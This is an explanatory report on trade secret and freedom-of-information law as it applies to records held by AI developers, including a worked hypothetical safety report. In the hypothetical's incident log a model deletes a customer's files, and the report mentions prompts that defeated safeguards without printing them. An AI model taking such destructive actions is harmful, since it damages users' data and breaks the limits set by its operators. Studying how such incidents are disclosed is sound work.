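# Protecting commercially sensitive information when regulators and auditors access company records

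## What is commercially sensitive information, and from whom is it being protected?

Commercially sensitive information is information that a business keeps private because other businesses could profit from having it. It can include formulas, source code, prices, customer lists and unpublished test results. Outsiders often have good reasons to see it. A regulator may want to know whether a product is safe, a court may need evidence, and a journalist may want to find out what the regulator knew. Lawmakers have spent decades working out who may see such records, and on what terms, in fields such as pesticides and medicines. The question now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they keep private much of what they record about hazards, tests, incidents and safeguards.

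### Trade secrets and confidential commercial information

The law protects some of this information as trade secrets. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists three conditions that the great majority of countries apply. The information must not be generally known or easily available to people in the relevant line of business. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The holder must also take reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as limiting access and having partners sign confidentiality agreements. The U.S. Code (2021) sets out much the same conditions and applies them to nearly any kind of business, scientific or technical information. A street-food seller's soup recipe can be a trade secret, and so can a record of failed experiments, since a rival could use it to avoid repeating them.

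Confidential commercial information is a wider class than trade secrets. It covers any business information that may be protected under a disclosure law, meaning a freedom of information or access to information law that gives people a right to request records. The main US disclosure law, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), has an exemption that lets agencies withhold both trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* recounts a dispute over those words, which began when a newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating store received in food-stamp payments every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the sales figures, and in 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the figures were confidential. Sales figures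 contain no technique that anyone could copy, but a store would still not want its competitors to have them.

A trade secret loses its legal protection once the information becomes public. An inventor who takes out a patent, by contrast, publishes the invention and in return can stop anyone else from using it for a fixed term, including people who came up with it on their own. A trade secret needs no registration and has no fixed term, but its owner can't stop a rival from using the same information if the rival discovers it independently or, in general, works it out by taking apart a product on sale.

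*Kewanee Oil v. Bicron*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1974, shows the strength and limit of trade secret rights. Former employees of a crystal manufacturer had joined a new competitor, which grew a 17-inch crystal within about eight months of its founding. The trial court barred them from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets the manufacturer claimed, but only until the information became public or they got it from someone entitled to pass it on. The Supreme Court made the same point about property rights in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), where it said that a holder who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses their property right in it.

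In *Kewanee*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret stays secret when its holder reveals it to someone obliged not to use or disclose it, such as an employee or a licensee. The same can apply to an inspector with a duty of confidence, so a company can in principle show an overseer its secrets without losing their legal protection. This is particularly important to AI developers, who rely heavily on trade secret law. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, from October 2026, companies are turning to trade secret lawsuits partly because other intellectual property law gives AI technology little protection.

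### Overseers, the public and competitors

Overseers, the public and competitors may all want a company's records. An overseer is anyone outside the company with a mandate to check its conduct, such as a regulator, a court-appointed expert or an auditor. The public includes customers, journalists, researchers and people exposed to the product's risks. Competitors want to catch up with the company or undercut its prices.

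Overseers often need the most detailed information. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), published by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes how the access needed varies for AI. A researcher looking for discriminatory outcomes may need only a system's inputs and outputs, while someone judging how much damage a criminal could do with a large language model may need far deeper access. The agency also warned that giving outsiders access can endanger a developer's trade secrets and its controls against misuse. The danger to those controls comes mainly from members of the public who would use the information to do harm, rather than from competitors.

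Disclosure laws do a poor job of separating competitors from the rest of the public. In its guidance *Consideration of the applicant’s identity or motives*, the UK's information regulator, the ICO, tells public authorities to treat nearly every release as a release to the whole world. With a few exceptions, such as vexatious requests, officials may not consider who is asking or why, so a company's closest rival should get the same answer as any other applicant.

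Businesses use these laws heavily. Kwoka (2016), in *Inside FOIA, Inc.*, studied US agencies' request logs from 2013 and found that commercial requesters made 69% of requests to the Securities and Exchange Commission and 79% of those to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). These shares overstate how often businesses seek information about rivals. The EPA estimated that 80% of the requests it had historically received concerned environmental records for a particular property, most often from consultants checking a site before a sale. Still, some businesses did seek information about competitors, and a company whose file sits with a regulator cannot know which kind of requester will ask for it.

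Publicity can also harm a company without reducing its advantage over rivals, and trade secret law treats that harm differently. In a footnote to *Monsanto*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a disclosure that reveals a pesticide's harmful side effects. Profits fall because customers value the product less, but the company keeps its edge over competitors, so it has not lost a trade secret. This distinction matters for safety records, where the passage a company most wants to hide may contain bad news but no technique. A disclosure law may still protect bad news as confidential commercial information if the company meets that law's own test.

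### Reading a record and releasing it

Letting an overseer read a record and letting the public have it are different legal acts, as *Monsanto* illustrates. Pesticide makers must give the EPA health, safety and environmental data when they apply to register a product, and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing its data. In 1978 Congress changed the pesticide law to let the EPA rely on one company's data when judging a later company's application, subject to a period of exclusive use and rules on compensation. The change also let the agency release much of the safety data to the public. Monsanto did not dispute the government's power to regulate pesticides, but argued that using and disclosing its data in these ways took its property without the compensation that the US Constitution requires.

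The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property, but held that Monsanto's claim depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or releasing data from those years could amount to a taking, for which the government would owe compensation. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted after September 1978 because it knew the new terms when it submitted them. The Court also rejected the claim for data from before October 1972, when the pesticide law did not address confidentiality. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on the pre-1972 data. A separate criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, already forbade federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and O'Connor thought any company would have relied on it. She also argued that a company that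 accepts an agency's internal use of its data has not necessarily accepted publication.

O'Connor's distinction is sound, but an agency's internal use of data can also harm a company commercially. If an agency approves a rival's product based on Monsanto's tests, the rival saves the cost of running its own, even if it never sees the data. The majority counted this as a loss of the competitive edge. So a company that gives a regulator or auditor access to its records has reason to ask for limits on how they are used, as well as a promise not to publish them.

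The same split has appeared in AI. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in May 2026 that its AI testing center had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, some of them on still unreleased models. Mandatory publication has met more resistance. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, sued to block it. xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, answer that the law demands only the equivalent of an ingredient label. The trial court denied xAI an injunction, and the appeal judges appeared skeptical of its challenge at a hearing on November 18, according to Atkins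 (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Whether a summary reveals a secret depends largely on how detailed it must be. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries, which makes it harder to argue that compliance must give away a secret.

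Some scholars think that courts now give such property claims too much weight. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor, argues that older, largely forgotten Supreme Court cases put the public's right to know ahead of trade secrecy, and that many ordinary product disclosures would have been impossible without those rulings. In *Monsanto*, the Court quotes one such case, from 1919, which held that a manufacturer's right to keep its processes secret must yield to the state's right to require a fair description of the product's nature.

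### Company-held and government-held records

Most disclosure laws cover records that government holds. A few cover records inside companies, but a requester usually cannot obtain a document that has never left the company, however important it is to public safety.

In the leading US case, *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), private researchers working under a federal grant kept their data. The department that paid them had a contractual right to copies and had relied on a report based on the data, but it had never asked for the data. The Supreme Court held that FOIA did not apply to the data. As the U.S. Department of Justice's *What is an "Agency Record?"* (1980) explains, an agency must create or obtain a record before anyone can request it, and a right to obtain it is not enough. The report did count as an agency record, so what an overseer receives or writes down about a company's secrets can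 be open to request even when the underlying files are not. Congress later made an exception for certain research data from federal grants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004). The exception does not cover the records of a company that pays for its own research.

Once an agency takes a copy of a document, that copy can become subject to public records requests. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the department had to hand over copies of court decisions it had received while litigating tax cases. It was enough that the department had obtained the documents and controlled them when the request arrived, even though other people had written them and the issuing courts already made them available.

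A regulator that collects a safety record to check a company may therefore make that record accessible to everyone else. The regulator can still withhold it if an exemption applies, but its secrecy now depends on how an official, and perhaps a judge, interprets a statute, rather than on the company's own security measures and contracts.

Companies have long resisted sharing information on the grounds that others could use it against them. In May 2002, Congress was considering how to get the owners of power grids, networks and other infrastructure to tell the government about their weaknesses. Witnesses described companies' fear that competitors or opponents in court would exploit the information, according to Nextgov's *Sharing seen as critical for security* (2002). The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security* describes the proposed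 remedy, a special exemption from FOIA, which Congress enacted later that year.

In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated August 7, the US advocacy group Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department for the full text of a voluntary framework for disclosure and pre-release review of frontier models. By September, the group had gone to court over its requests (Protect Democracy, 2026). The framework is the government's own document, but later requests could seek whatever developers submit under it.

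### An invented safety report

Suppose an AI developer finishes a new model and writes a safety report on it before release. The report's four parts are the results of dangerous-capability tests, a description of a training method, the terms of a supplier's contract, and an incident log. Nobody outside the company has read the report.

The dangerous-capability tests measure whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as by planning a cyberattack or making a pathogen. An overseer gains the most from the results, because they bear directly on whether the safeguards are good enough. The public benefits from the overall scores. Competitors learn how strong the model is and perhaps how to improve their own tests, which is of modest value to them. An overseer also needs the exact prompts that got past the safeguards in order to repeat the test, but criminals would want those prompts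 too.

The training method is the part competitors want. If it made the model much cheaper to train, a rival who read three pages could save months of experiments. An overseer may need some of it, for example to check that the developer did not train the model on the test questions. Most of the public would gain little from the details. Similarly, the 1978 pesticide law opened test results to the public but did not authorize the release of manufacturing processes.

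The supplier's contract sets the price that the developer pays for data-center capacity. Rival developers could use the figure in their own negotiations, and the supplier's rivals could use it to underbid the supplier. An overseer seldom needs the price, though it might need to see a clause that restricts security testing. The secret belongs partly to the supplier, which may not know that the report exists. If a regulator obtains the report and someone requests it, the supplier and the developer both become affected companies, meaning companies whose information is in a record that someone else has requested.

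An entry in the incident log might describe how the model deleted a customer's files during a trial, what caused it, and which two fixes failed before a third worked. The customer, the public and the overseer all have an interest in the failure. A competitor would care more about the fixes, which could qualify as what WIPO describes as a "negative" trade secret. The developer may mainly fear lawsuits and lost sales, but under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, losing sales because of bad news is not the loss of a trade secret. Releasing the entry safely would mean separating the harm from the fixes, which may be difficult because a real log may describe both in the same sentence.

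## What must be shown to keep a record from public release?

Disclosure laws generally presume that government records are open, so the agency holding a record must usually justify withholding it, often with evidence from the affected company. What the agency must show varies by country and has changed several times in the United States. Sometimes it need only show that the company keeps the information private. In other cases it must show that release would do harm, or that the harm would outweigh the public's interest in knowing.

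### Exemption 4 and the old harm test

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. According to *Exemption 4*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Justice's guide to the law, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) rejected the broad definition of "trade secret" that courts use in ordinary trade secret disputes. Its narrower definition covers secret, commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes and devices that a business uses to make its goods, but not customer lists.

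Most business information must therefore qualify under the other half of the exemption. The agency must show that the information is commercial or financial, that it came from a person or organization outside the federal government, and that it is privileged or confidential. Congress never defined "confidential", and courts have disagreed about its meaning for fifty years.

In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit ruled that commercial information was confidential only if its release was likely either to make it harder for the government to get necessary information in the future or to substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. Other appeals courts adopted versions of this test. *Food Marketing Institute*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that courts consistently refused to count angry customers and bad publicity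 as competitive harm, so a company could not hide a hazard just because the news would embarrass it.

The D.C. Circuit narrowed its 1974 test in 1992 in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, a dispute over nuclear safety reports. The test would now apply only to information that companies had to submit. An agency could withhold information that a company had volunteered if the company did not customarily release it to the public. A regulator that persuaded a company to share a record could thus keep it secret more easily than one that used its legal powers to get it.

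### *Argus Leader* and the meaning of "confidential"

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the 1974 test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the case about stores' food-stamp sales. At a two-day trial, government witnesses explained that grocery chains use models of shoppers' behavior to decide where to build. The models rely on rivals' sales, which are expensive to estimate, and real figures would make them much more accurate. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, did not dispute that stores kept the figures private. It argued that any harm from releasing them would not be substantial, and the trial judge agreed. The Department of Agriculture chose not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association, the Food Marketing Institute, took over the case.

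The grocers won six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, consulted dictionaries from around the time Congress passed FOIA, which defined "confidential" as private or secret and didn't mention competitive harm. He concluded that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the harm need not be substantial or competitive but would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

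The words "at least" left open whether a company could rely on the exemption without a government promise of confidentiality. The Court did not have to decide this because the government had promised the stores confidentiality for decades. The question is still open. The Sixth Circuit put it off again in May in *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026) because the companies involved had signed confidentiality agreements.

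The U.S. Department of Justice tells agencies to check in each case whether the government assured the company that the record would be kept confidential. The assurance may be explicit, as in a regulation or a notice on a website, or implied by a long practice of protecting similar records. If an agency warns companies that it will publish certain information, the information they then submit is not confidential. A regulator of AI developers could use such assurances and warnings to decide in advance which parts of a safety record will be public.

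### The return of harm in another form

In 2016, Congress added its own harm requirement, under which an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The amendment did not apply to the newspaper's earlier request. For requests submitted after June 30, 2016, agencies must satisfy both the exemption and the amendment.

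The meaning of "harm" then became the main issue in the Second Circuit's *Seife v. FDA* (2022). Charles Seife, a science writer, wanted records about a drug for a fatal muscle disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug in 2016 even though the application's reviewers unanimously recommended against approval. The agency gave Seife more than 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the company's clinical study reports.

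The judges held that withholding a record under Exemption 4 requires foreseeable harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that submitted the information. The government had argued that the exemption protects confidentiality itself, so that releasing any confidential record does harm. The judges rejected this because the 2016 amendment would then add nothing. They also rejected Seife's argument that harm meant a measurable fall in the information's economic value.

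That standard was easy to meet. The drug company's head of corporate affairs described how rivals could use the study details to take shortcuts in their own research. Seife's expert replied that one type of information had only "small incremental value to competitors", which the judges treated as a concession that it had some value. They also held that FOIA has no exception for cases where disclosure would serve public health.

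The Sixth Circuit applied the requirement more closely, going through the records by category. A watchdog group had requested records from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, about two industry groups run by the law firm McGuireWoods and about the insurance on the authority's power plants. The firm's legal updates were a product it sold, and its client lists would help other firms, so the authority could withhold both, apart from names already public. It could also withhold the insurance terms, even after the policy had lapsed, because they would still reveal how the insurer assesses risk. But nobody had explained how releasing emails about scheduling a meeting or choosing a group's name would harm the firm, so the authority had to release them.

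LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026) summarizes an August ruling with a similar result for substantive material. The judge found competitive harm reasonably foreseeable and let the agency withhold parts of documents that Tyson Foods had submitted to get approval for climate-friendly beef labels. So far, the amendment has done more to help release trivial records than important ones.

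The requirement to show harm may have even less effect, because an agency can skip it if another law prohibits release. The Trade Secrets Act, which Justice O'Connor cited in *Monsanto*, may be such a law. Courts have generally treated that Act as covering the same information as Exemption 4. If they're right, agencies might never have to show harm under the exemption. The Yale Journal on Regulation article questions whether the two match, since their wording differs considerably. The Second Circuit left the point undecided.

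### Private information that is not commercial

A company can guard information carefully and still fail to keep it from public release, as the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025) shows. The center, a nonprofit news organization, wanted to report on diversity at federal contractors, so it asked for the workforce reports that contractors with more than one location had filed from 2016 to 2020. Each report gave the number of employees in ten broad job categories, such as professionals and laborers, broken down by sex and by race or ethnicity.

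The U.S. Department of Labor had too many contractors to consult one by one, so it published a notice in the government's official journal, posted it online and emailed every contractor it had an address for (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026). It then released the reports of contractors that did not object. By the court's count, it withheld 16,755 reports submitted by 4,141 contractors that objected.

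Five objectors served as test cases, including Allied Universal, a security company that sells guards' time by the hour. The department argued that the number of guards shows how many hours the company can supply. The judges replied that sales and profits also depend on wages, schedules, work locations and overheads, none of which appeared in the reports. They held that information is commercial only if it is itself for sale or describes an exchange of goods or services for profit, so a loose connection to profit is not enough. The department released nearly 16,800 reports in February 2026.

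This ruling will probably make few safety records public. The Ninth Circuit, citing a 1983 decision, listed documents about the health and safety experience of a company's products as an example of commercial information. An AI developer's test results and incident reports look much like those documents, while the size of its safety team looks more like the workforce data.

### Canada's section 20

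Section 20(1) of Justice Canada's *Access to Information Act* (1985) obliges federal institutions to refuse requests on any of four general grounds:

- **(a)** The record contains a company's trade secrets.
- **(b)** It contains confidential financial, commercial, scientific or technical information that a company supplied and consistently treats as confidential.
- **(c)** Its release could reasonably be expected to cause a company material financial loss or gain, or to prejudice its competitive position.
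- **(d)** Its release could reasonably be expected to interfere with a company's contractual or other negotiations.

A further ground, (b.1), protects details of weaknesses in a company's buildings or networks that it supplied in confidence for government emergency planning.

The leading interpretation comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's 2012 decision in *Merck Frosst Canada Ltd. v. Canada (Health)*. Requesters had asked for Merck's applications to sell an asthma drug and the government reviewers' notes. Smart & Biggar's *Supreme Court clarifies access to information principles* reports that the court dismissed Merck's appeal against release.

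To be a trade secret under ground (a), a plan, process, tool, mechanism or compound must meet four conditions, which Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada considers application of Access to Information Act* covers in its account of the case. It must be known to only one person or a fairly small number of people. Its holder must have acted with the intention of keeping it secret. It must have an industrial or commercial use. Finally, the holder must have an interest in it, such as an economic one, that deserves legal protection.

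Ground (b) requires no proof of harm, but it covers only information the company supplied. The law firm Blakes (2012) explains that it generally does not cover officials' own observations. A regulator's critical notes on a safety report may therefore be easier to obtain than the report itself.

Ground (c) does require a risk of harm "considerably above a mere possibility", though the company need not prove that harm is more likely than not. Smart & Biggar note that giving competitors a head start can count as harm. Even where a ground applies, officials may have to separate out and release the unprotected parts, as TheCourt.ca's *Merck Frosst Canada Ltd. v. Minister of Health* (2012) discusses.

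In practice, failing the harm test can lead to release. In the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Health Canada (Re)* (2025), the Canadian Automobile Association objected to releasing short passages about it in records on campfire smoke. The association called the passages misinformation that could create a "future risk", but gave no evidence of how. The Commissioner ordered release and repeated the Supreme Court's warning to be skeptical when a company says the public will misunderstand. In *Fisheries and Oceans Canada (Re)* (2026), the Commissioner ordered the release of commercial information about a port project because the department could not show that all of it met the tests. Information can also lose protection over time. In *Health Canada (Re)* (2026), the department and the drug company both accepted that too much time had passed to withhold submissions about an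 old medicine.

### When the public interest outweighs the company's

Canadian officials may release information protected on any ground except trade secrets if release is in the public interest as it relates to public health, public safety or the environment, and that interest clearly outweighs the company's loss. The statute uses the word "may", but the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada takes the view that institutions must at least consider release.

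Safety can also weigh against release. In one case, an institution argued that technical details of an oil refinery's containment system would help anyone who wanted to attack it, and the Commissioner's office agreed that this risk outweighed the public's interest in the details.

Officials can't use section 20(1) to withhold the results of product or environmental testing that the government carried out or commissioned, unless the testing was a paid service for someone outside government. They must also explain the test methods in writing.

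Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has a broader balancing test. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests. An authority can withhold such information only if the public interest in doing so outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and the interest need not concern health or safety. Section 43 is among the 17 of the Act's 25 exemption provisions that have this test, according to The Constitution Unit's *Balancing the Public Interest*. A different exemption, for information whose release would be a breach of confidence, has no such test, although the law of confidence has its own public-interest defense.

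Under the EU's 2001 regulation on access to its institutions' documents, an institution must refuse access if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The EU courts expect the institution to point to a foreseeable risk, not a hypothetical one, and normally leave the requester to establish the overriding interest. A 2006 regulation presumes that this interest exists for information about emissions into the environment.

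| System | Must anyone prove harm? | Who proves it? | Can the public interest override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Exemption 4 | Yes, for requests since mid-2016, unless another law forbids release | The agency, usually with evidence from the company | No |
| Canada, grounds (a) and (b) | No | The institution or company must still prove that the ground applies | Not for trade secrets; for (b), yes, on health, safety or environmental grounds |
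| Canada, grounds (c) and (d) | Yes | The institution or the company | Yes, on the same grounds |
| UK, section 43 | Not for trade secrets; otherwise yes | The public authority | Yes, on any ground of public interest |
| EU institutions | Yes | The institution | Yes, but the requester normally has to make the case |

### The invented safety report under US and Canadian law

Suppose the AI developer has given its safety report to a regulator that promised confidentiality, and a journalist requests it. The training method in the report stays secret in both countries. In Canada it is probably a trade secret, so even a threat to public safety could not justify releasing it under section 20. In the United States it may not meet the narrow definition of a trade secret, because it would qualify only if a court treated an AI model as manufactured goods. It would still be confidential commercial information,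 though, and giving it to rivals would obviously harm the developer.

The price in the supplier's contract is also protected from release in both countries. US courts regularly treat prices as commercial, and Canada protects the price because its release could affect the supplier's negotiations with other customers. But Canadian officials could release a clause that restricts security testing if the danger to the public clearly outweighed the harm to the companies. American officials would only have to consider whether releasing the clause would harm either company's business.

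Whether the results of the dangerous-capability tests can be withheld depends partly on who ran the tests. If the developer did, a US agency could probably withhold unpublished scores by explaining what competitors would learn from them. Canadian officials could withhold them under ground (b) without showing harm, but could also decide that public safety justified release. If a government laboratory ran the tests, section 20(1) would probably not protect the results in Canada, assuming that an AI model counts as a product. In the United States, results that an agency produces itself don't come from an outside person, so Exemption 4 would not cover them either, except where they repeated the developer's information.

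Exemption 4 is a poor fit for the prompts that defeated the safeguards. The danger is mainly to the public, but only harm to the developer's business counts under the exemption. An official worried about criminals using the prompts might need another exemption, such as the one for classified national security information. In Canada, officials considering release in the public interest could weigh the danger directly, as they did with the refinery.

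US and Canadian law differ most over the incident log, which records that a model deleted a customer's files. Under the 1974 test, a US agency could not have withheld the log merely because it would drive customers away. The Second Circuit wrote of "commercial or financial" harm, which is broad enough to include lost sales, though the evidence in that case was about competitors. An agency could now try to withhold the log on that basis, and no public interest could override the exemption. In Canada, lost sales could also count as a material financial loss, but officials could release the account of the failure if it concerned public safety. Deleting one business's files might not be serious enough, but shutting down a hospital's network would be a much stronger case for release. In either country, officials would try to redact the technical fixes and release whatever else they could.

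### Should it be easy to keep company records secret?

The main argument for a low threshold is that companies share more information when they trust the government to keep it confidential. In *Argus Leader*, the US Supreme Court suggested that FOIA's exemptions exist partly to give companies enough assurance to cooperate with federal programs and supply vital information. The argument is most persuasive when companies can refuse to share. Some AI developers, for example, let the US government test unreleased models under agreements, and a developer that expected its results to reach competitors could decline to sign.

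The argument is weaker when the law compels a company to hand over a record, although the company may then write less down. The D.C. Circuit distinguished compelled records from others on this basis in 1992. The Supreme Court abandoned that distinction because one word in a statute should not have two meanings, but it did not show that the distinction was bad policy.

The argument against a low threshold is that it lets the company decide what stays secret. The Yale Journal on Regulation article observes that the more a hazard would alarm customers or workers, the more closely a company is likely to guard it, and under *Argus Leader*, guarding information closely makes it confidential. The article contrasts this with *Teich v. FDA* (1990), in which a judge found that the public benefit of releasing animal studies on the safety of Dow Corning's breast implants far exceeded the negligible competitive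 harm. The judge remarked that secrecy would leave other manufacturers to sell dangerous products unknowingly. In 1999, the D.C. Circuit refused to weigh public benefit against competitive harm in this way. As a compromise, the article proposes protecting only information that a company could reasonably regard as confidential.

*Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* also argues that the 2019 decision made it easier for firms to hide damaging information, but it describes two later appeals court rulings as hopeful because they interpreted the exemption more narrowly. *Seife* is a reason for caution, because the requester's evidence of a troubled drug approval made no difference once the company had described some benefit to its rivals from disclosure.

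Canada sets a low threshold for withholding information that companies supply, but allows officials to override that protection for safety reasons. This deals with hazards better, because officials can disclose a hazard without revealing the company's methods. It also gives companies less certainty, since an official may decide years later that the public interest outweighs confidentiality. Developers that share records voluntarily might respond by sharing fewer of them, so an override is easier to justify for records that the law requires them to file.

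## How is an affected company notified, how can it appeal, and who can issue a binding order?

Disclosure laws usually give an affected company some warning of a request and a chance to object, because an exemption is little use to the company once the record is public. They usually also give the requester a way to challenge a refusal. In Canada, Britain and Australia, an information commissioner can settle the dispute with a binding order, which the holder of the record must obey unless it is overturned. In the United States, a court is the only body outside the agency that can issue such an order.

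### Notice to the company in Canada

A Canadian federal institution that plans to release a company's information must first try to warn the company. Section 27 of the Access to Information Act (Justice Canada's consolidated text) applies when officials have reason to believe a record might contain trade secrets or other information covered by section 20(1). They must send written notice within 30 days of receiving the access request, or later if they have extended their deadline because the request is large or requires consultation. The notice must describe the part of the record that concerns the company. For the invented AI safety report, the developer would get a notice about the training method, and its supplier would get one about the contract price.

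The notice starts two deadlines under section 28. The company has 20 days to explain, normally in writing, why the record should stay secret. The institution must decide within 30 days of the notice, so it may have only ten days to consider an objection that arrives on day 20. If it decides to release the record, it sends the company a written decision and waits another 20 days before releasing it.

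During that wait, the company can ask the Federal Court under section 44 to review the decision, and the institution then keeps the record until the case ends. If the company doesn't ask for a review, the requester gets the record as soon as the 20 days are up.

According to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Frequently asked questions*, companies cannot complain to the Commissioner about how an institution has applied exemptions to their information. They must go to court, where the loser normally pays the costs. A large AI developer could easily afford this, but a small supplier might decide that keeping one price confidential is not worth a lawsuit.

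An institution that intends to withhold a record does not have to notify the company. The company may not learn of the request until the requester challenges the refusal.

### The requester's complaint to the Commissioner

A requester who is refused a record has 60 days to complain to the Information Commissioner, who is independent of the government. The Commissioner can summon witnesses, enter government offices and read the disputed record in full. Under section 36, as published by Justice Canada, an institution may not withhold any record covered by the Act from the Commissioner, although a special rule applies to records protected by legal privilege. The main gap is cabinet documents, which the Act excludes. Commissioner Caroline Maynard said in October, "I see secret, top secret, legal opinions, basically everything but cabinet confidence" (quoted in Legree, 2026, *Liberals set to update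 access-to-information law*).

The Commissioner's investigation is a form of closed review, in which a judge or commissioner examines a disputed record without showing it to the requester or the public. The investigation is private, and nobody taking part has a right to see or answer what the others tell the Commissioner. A company can therefore explain exactly why a passage is valuable without giving the secret away, but the requester may have to argue against claims they have never seen.

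Until 2019, the Commissioner could only recommend that an institution release a record. Under section 36.1, the Commissioner can now order the institution to release the record or reconsider its refusal, and can attach conditions. This power applies to complaints from requesters but not to investigations the Commissioner starts herself.

Before ordering the release of a company's information, the Commissioner must make every reasonable effort to notify the company, which has 20 days to respond under section 36.3. The institution must help by telling the Commissioner which companies it notified, or would have notified if it had planned to release the record.

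The Commissioner then sends the institution an initial report containing the intended order and asks what it will do. The law treats the institution as receiving the final report that follows on the fifth business day after the report's date. Section 41 gives the requester and the institution 30 business days from then to apply to the Federal Court. If neither applies, a company that took part in the investigation and received the report has another 10 business days to apply. If nobody applies, the order takes effect on the 41st business day, or on the 31st if only the requester and the institution received the report.

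An application to the court automatically stays (suspends) the order until the case is finally over. The company does not have to persuade a judge that it has a strong case or that immediate release would harm it. The undisputed parts of the order can take effect sooner only if everyone who received the report agrees in writing.

Most complaints never get that far. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists 5,839 new complaints about all kinds of records in the year to March 2026. Nearly half concerned late responses or time extensions. The office found 662 complaints well founded and stopped investigating another 1,930, most often because the requester had since received a response.

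### Proof and secrecy in the Federal Court

Under section 44.1, the Federal Court hears these cases afresh. The judge decides whether the institution may release the record, rather than whether the institution or the Commissioner reached a reasonable conclusion. A company that argued its case badly the first time therefore gets another chance.

The burden of proof depends on who applies to court. According to Justice Canada, section 48 requires the institution to justify withholding the record if it or the requester applied for review of the Commissioner's findings. If the company applied, it must show that the institution is not allowed to release the record. A company that joins someone else's case to argue for an exemption has the same burden. Section 48 does not mention the application a company can make earlier under section 44, but in *Merck Frosst* the Supreme Court of Canada put the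 burden on the company there as well.

Section 46 lets the judge read the whole record, even if the institution claims privilege or cites another law. Section 47 requires the court to take every reasonable precaution against revealing protected information, which can mean closing the courtroom or hearing one side without the other. If a company wins its section 44 case, the judge orders the institution not to release the record. When an institution successfully challenges a Commissioner's order, the judge declares that it does not have to comply.

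### Designation, notice and objection in the United States

US agencies follow a procedure that President Ronald Reagan set out in June 1987. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Order on Business Data Issued* (1987) says that most agencies were already warning companies about requests, but business groups disliked how some of them did it and had been asking Congress to write the practice into FOIA. That effort had faded by the end of 1986. Reagan instead told agencies to adopt regulations with the same basic steps, which appear in EPIC's *Executive Order 12600* (2008), a reprint of the order by a US privacy group:

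1. The company marks the passages it considers sensitive when it submits the record, or within a reasonable time afterwards.
2. If someone requests the record and the agency thinks it may have to release those passages, it notifies the company. It must also do this for unmarked passages if it has reason to believe that their release could cause substantial competitive harm.
3. The company has a reasonable period to object and to give all its grounds.
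4. The agency considers the objections. If it rejects any of them, it explains why in writing a reasonable number of days before a stated release date.

The agency also tells the requester that it is consulting the company. The order lets each agency set the number of days, whereas Canada sets it by statute.

As in Canada, an agency need not notify the company if it has decided to withhold the record. Notice is also unnecessary if the information is already public or a law other than FOIA requires its release. A company that had the chance to mark a passage and didn't may lose its right to notice, unless the agency has substantial reason to expect competitive harm. Marking everything is also risky, because an agency can skip the consultation if a marking is "obviously frivolous", although it must still warn the company before release.

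The order predates *Argus Leader* and still refers to substantial competitive harm. *Reverse FOIA*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Justice's guide to the law, advises agencies to use the notice to ask questions that matter after that decision, such as whether the company actually keeps the information private. An AI developer should therefore be ready to describe its internal access rules, any promise of confidentiality it received, and what its rivals would gain from disclosure.

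### Reverse suits and the Trade Secrets Act

If the agency rejects the company's objections, the company can bring a reverse suit, which asks a court to stop the agency from releasing the record. It is called "reverse" because in the usual FOIA lawsuit, a requester sues to have a record released.

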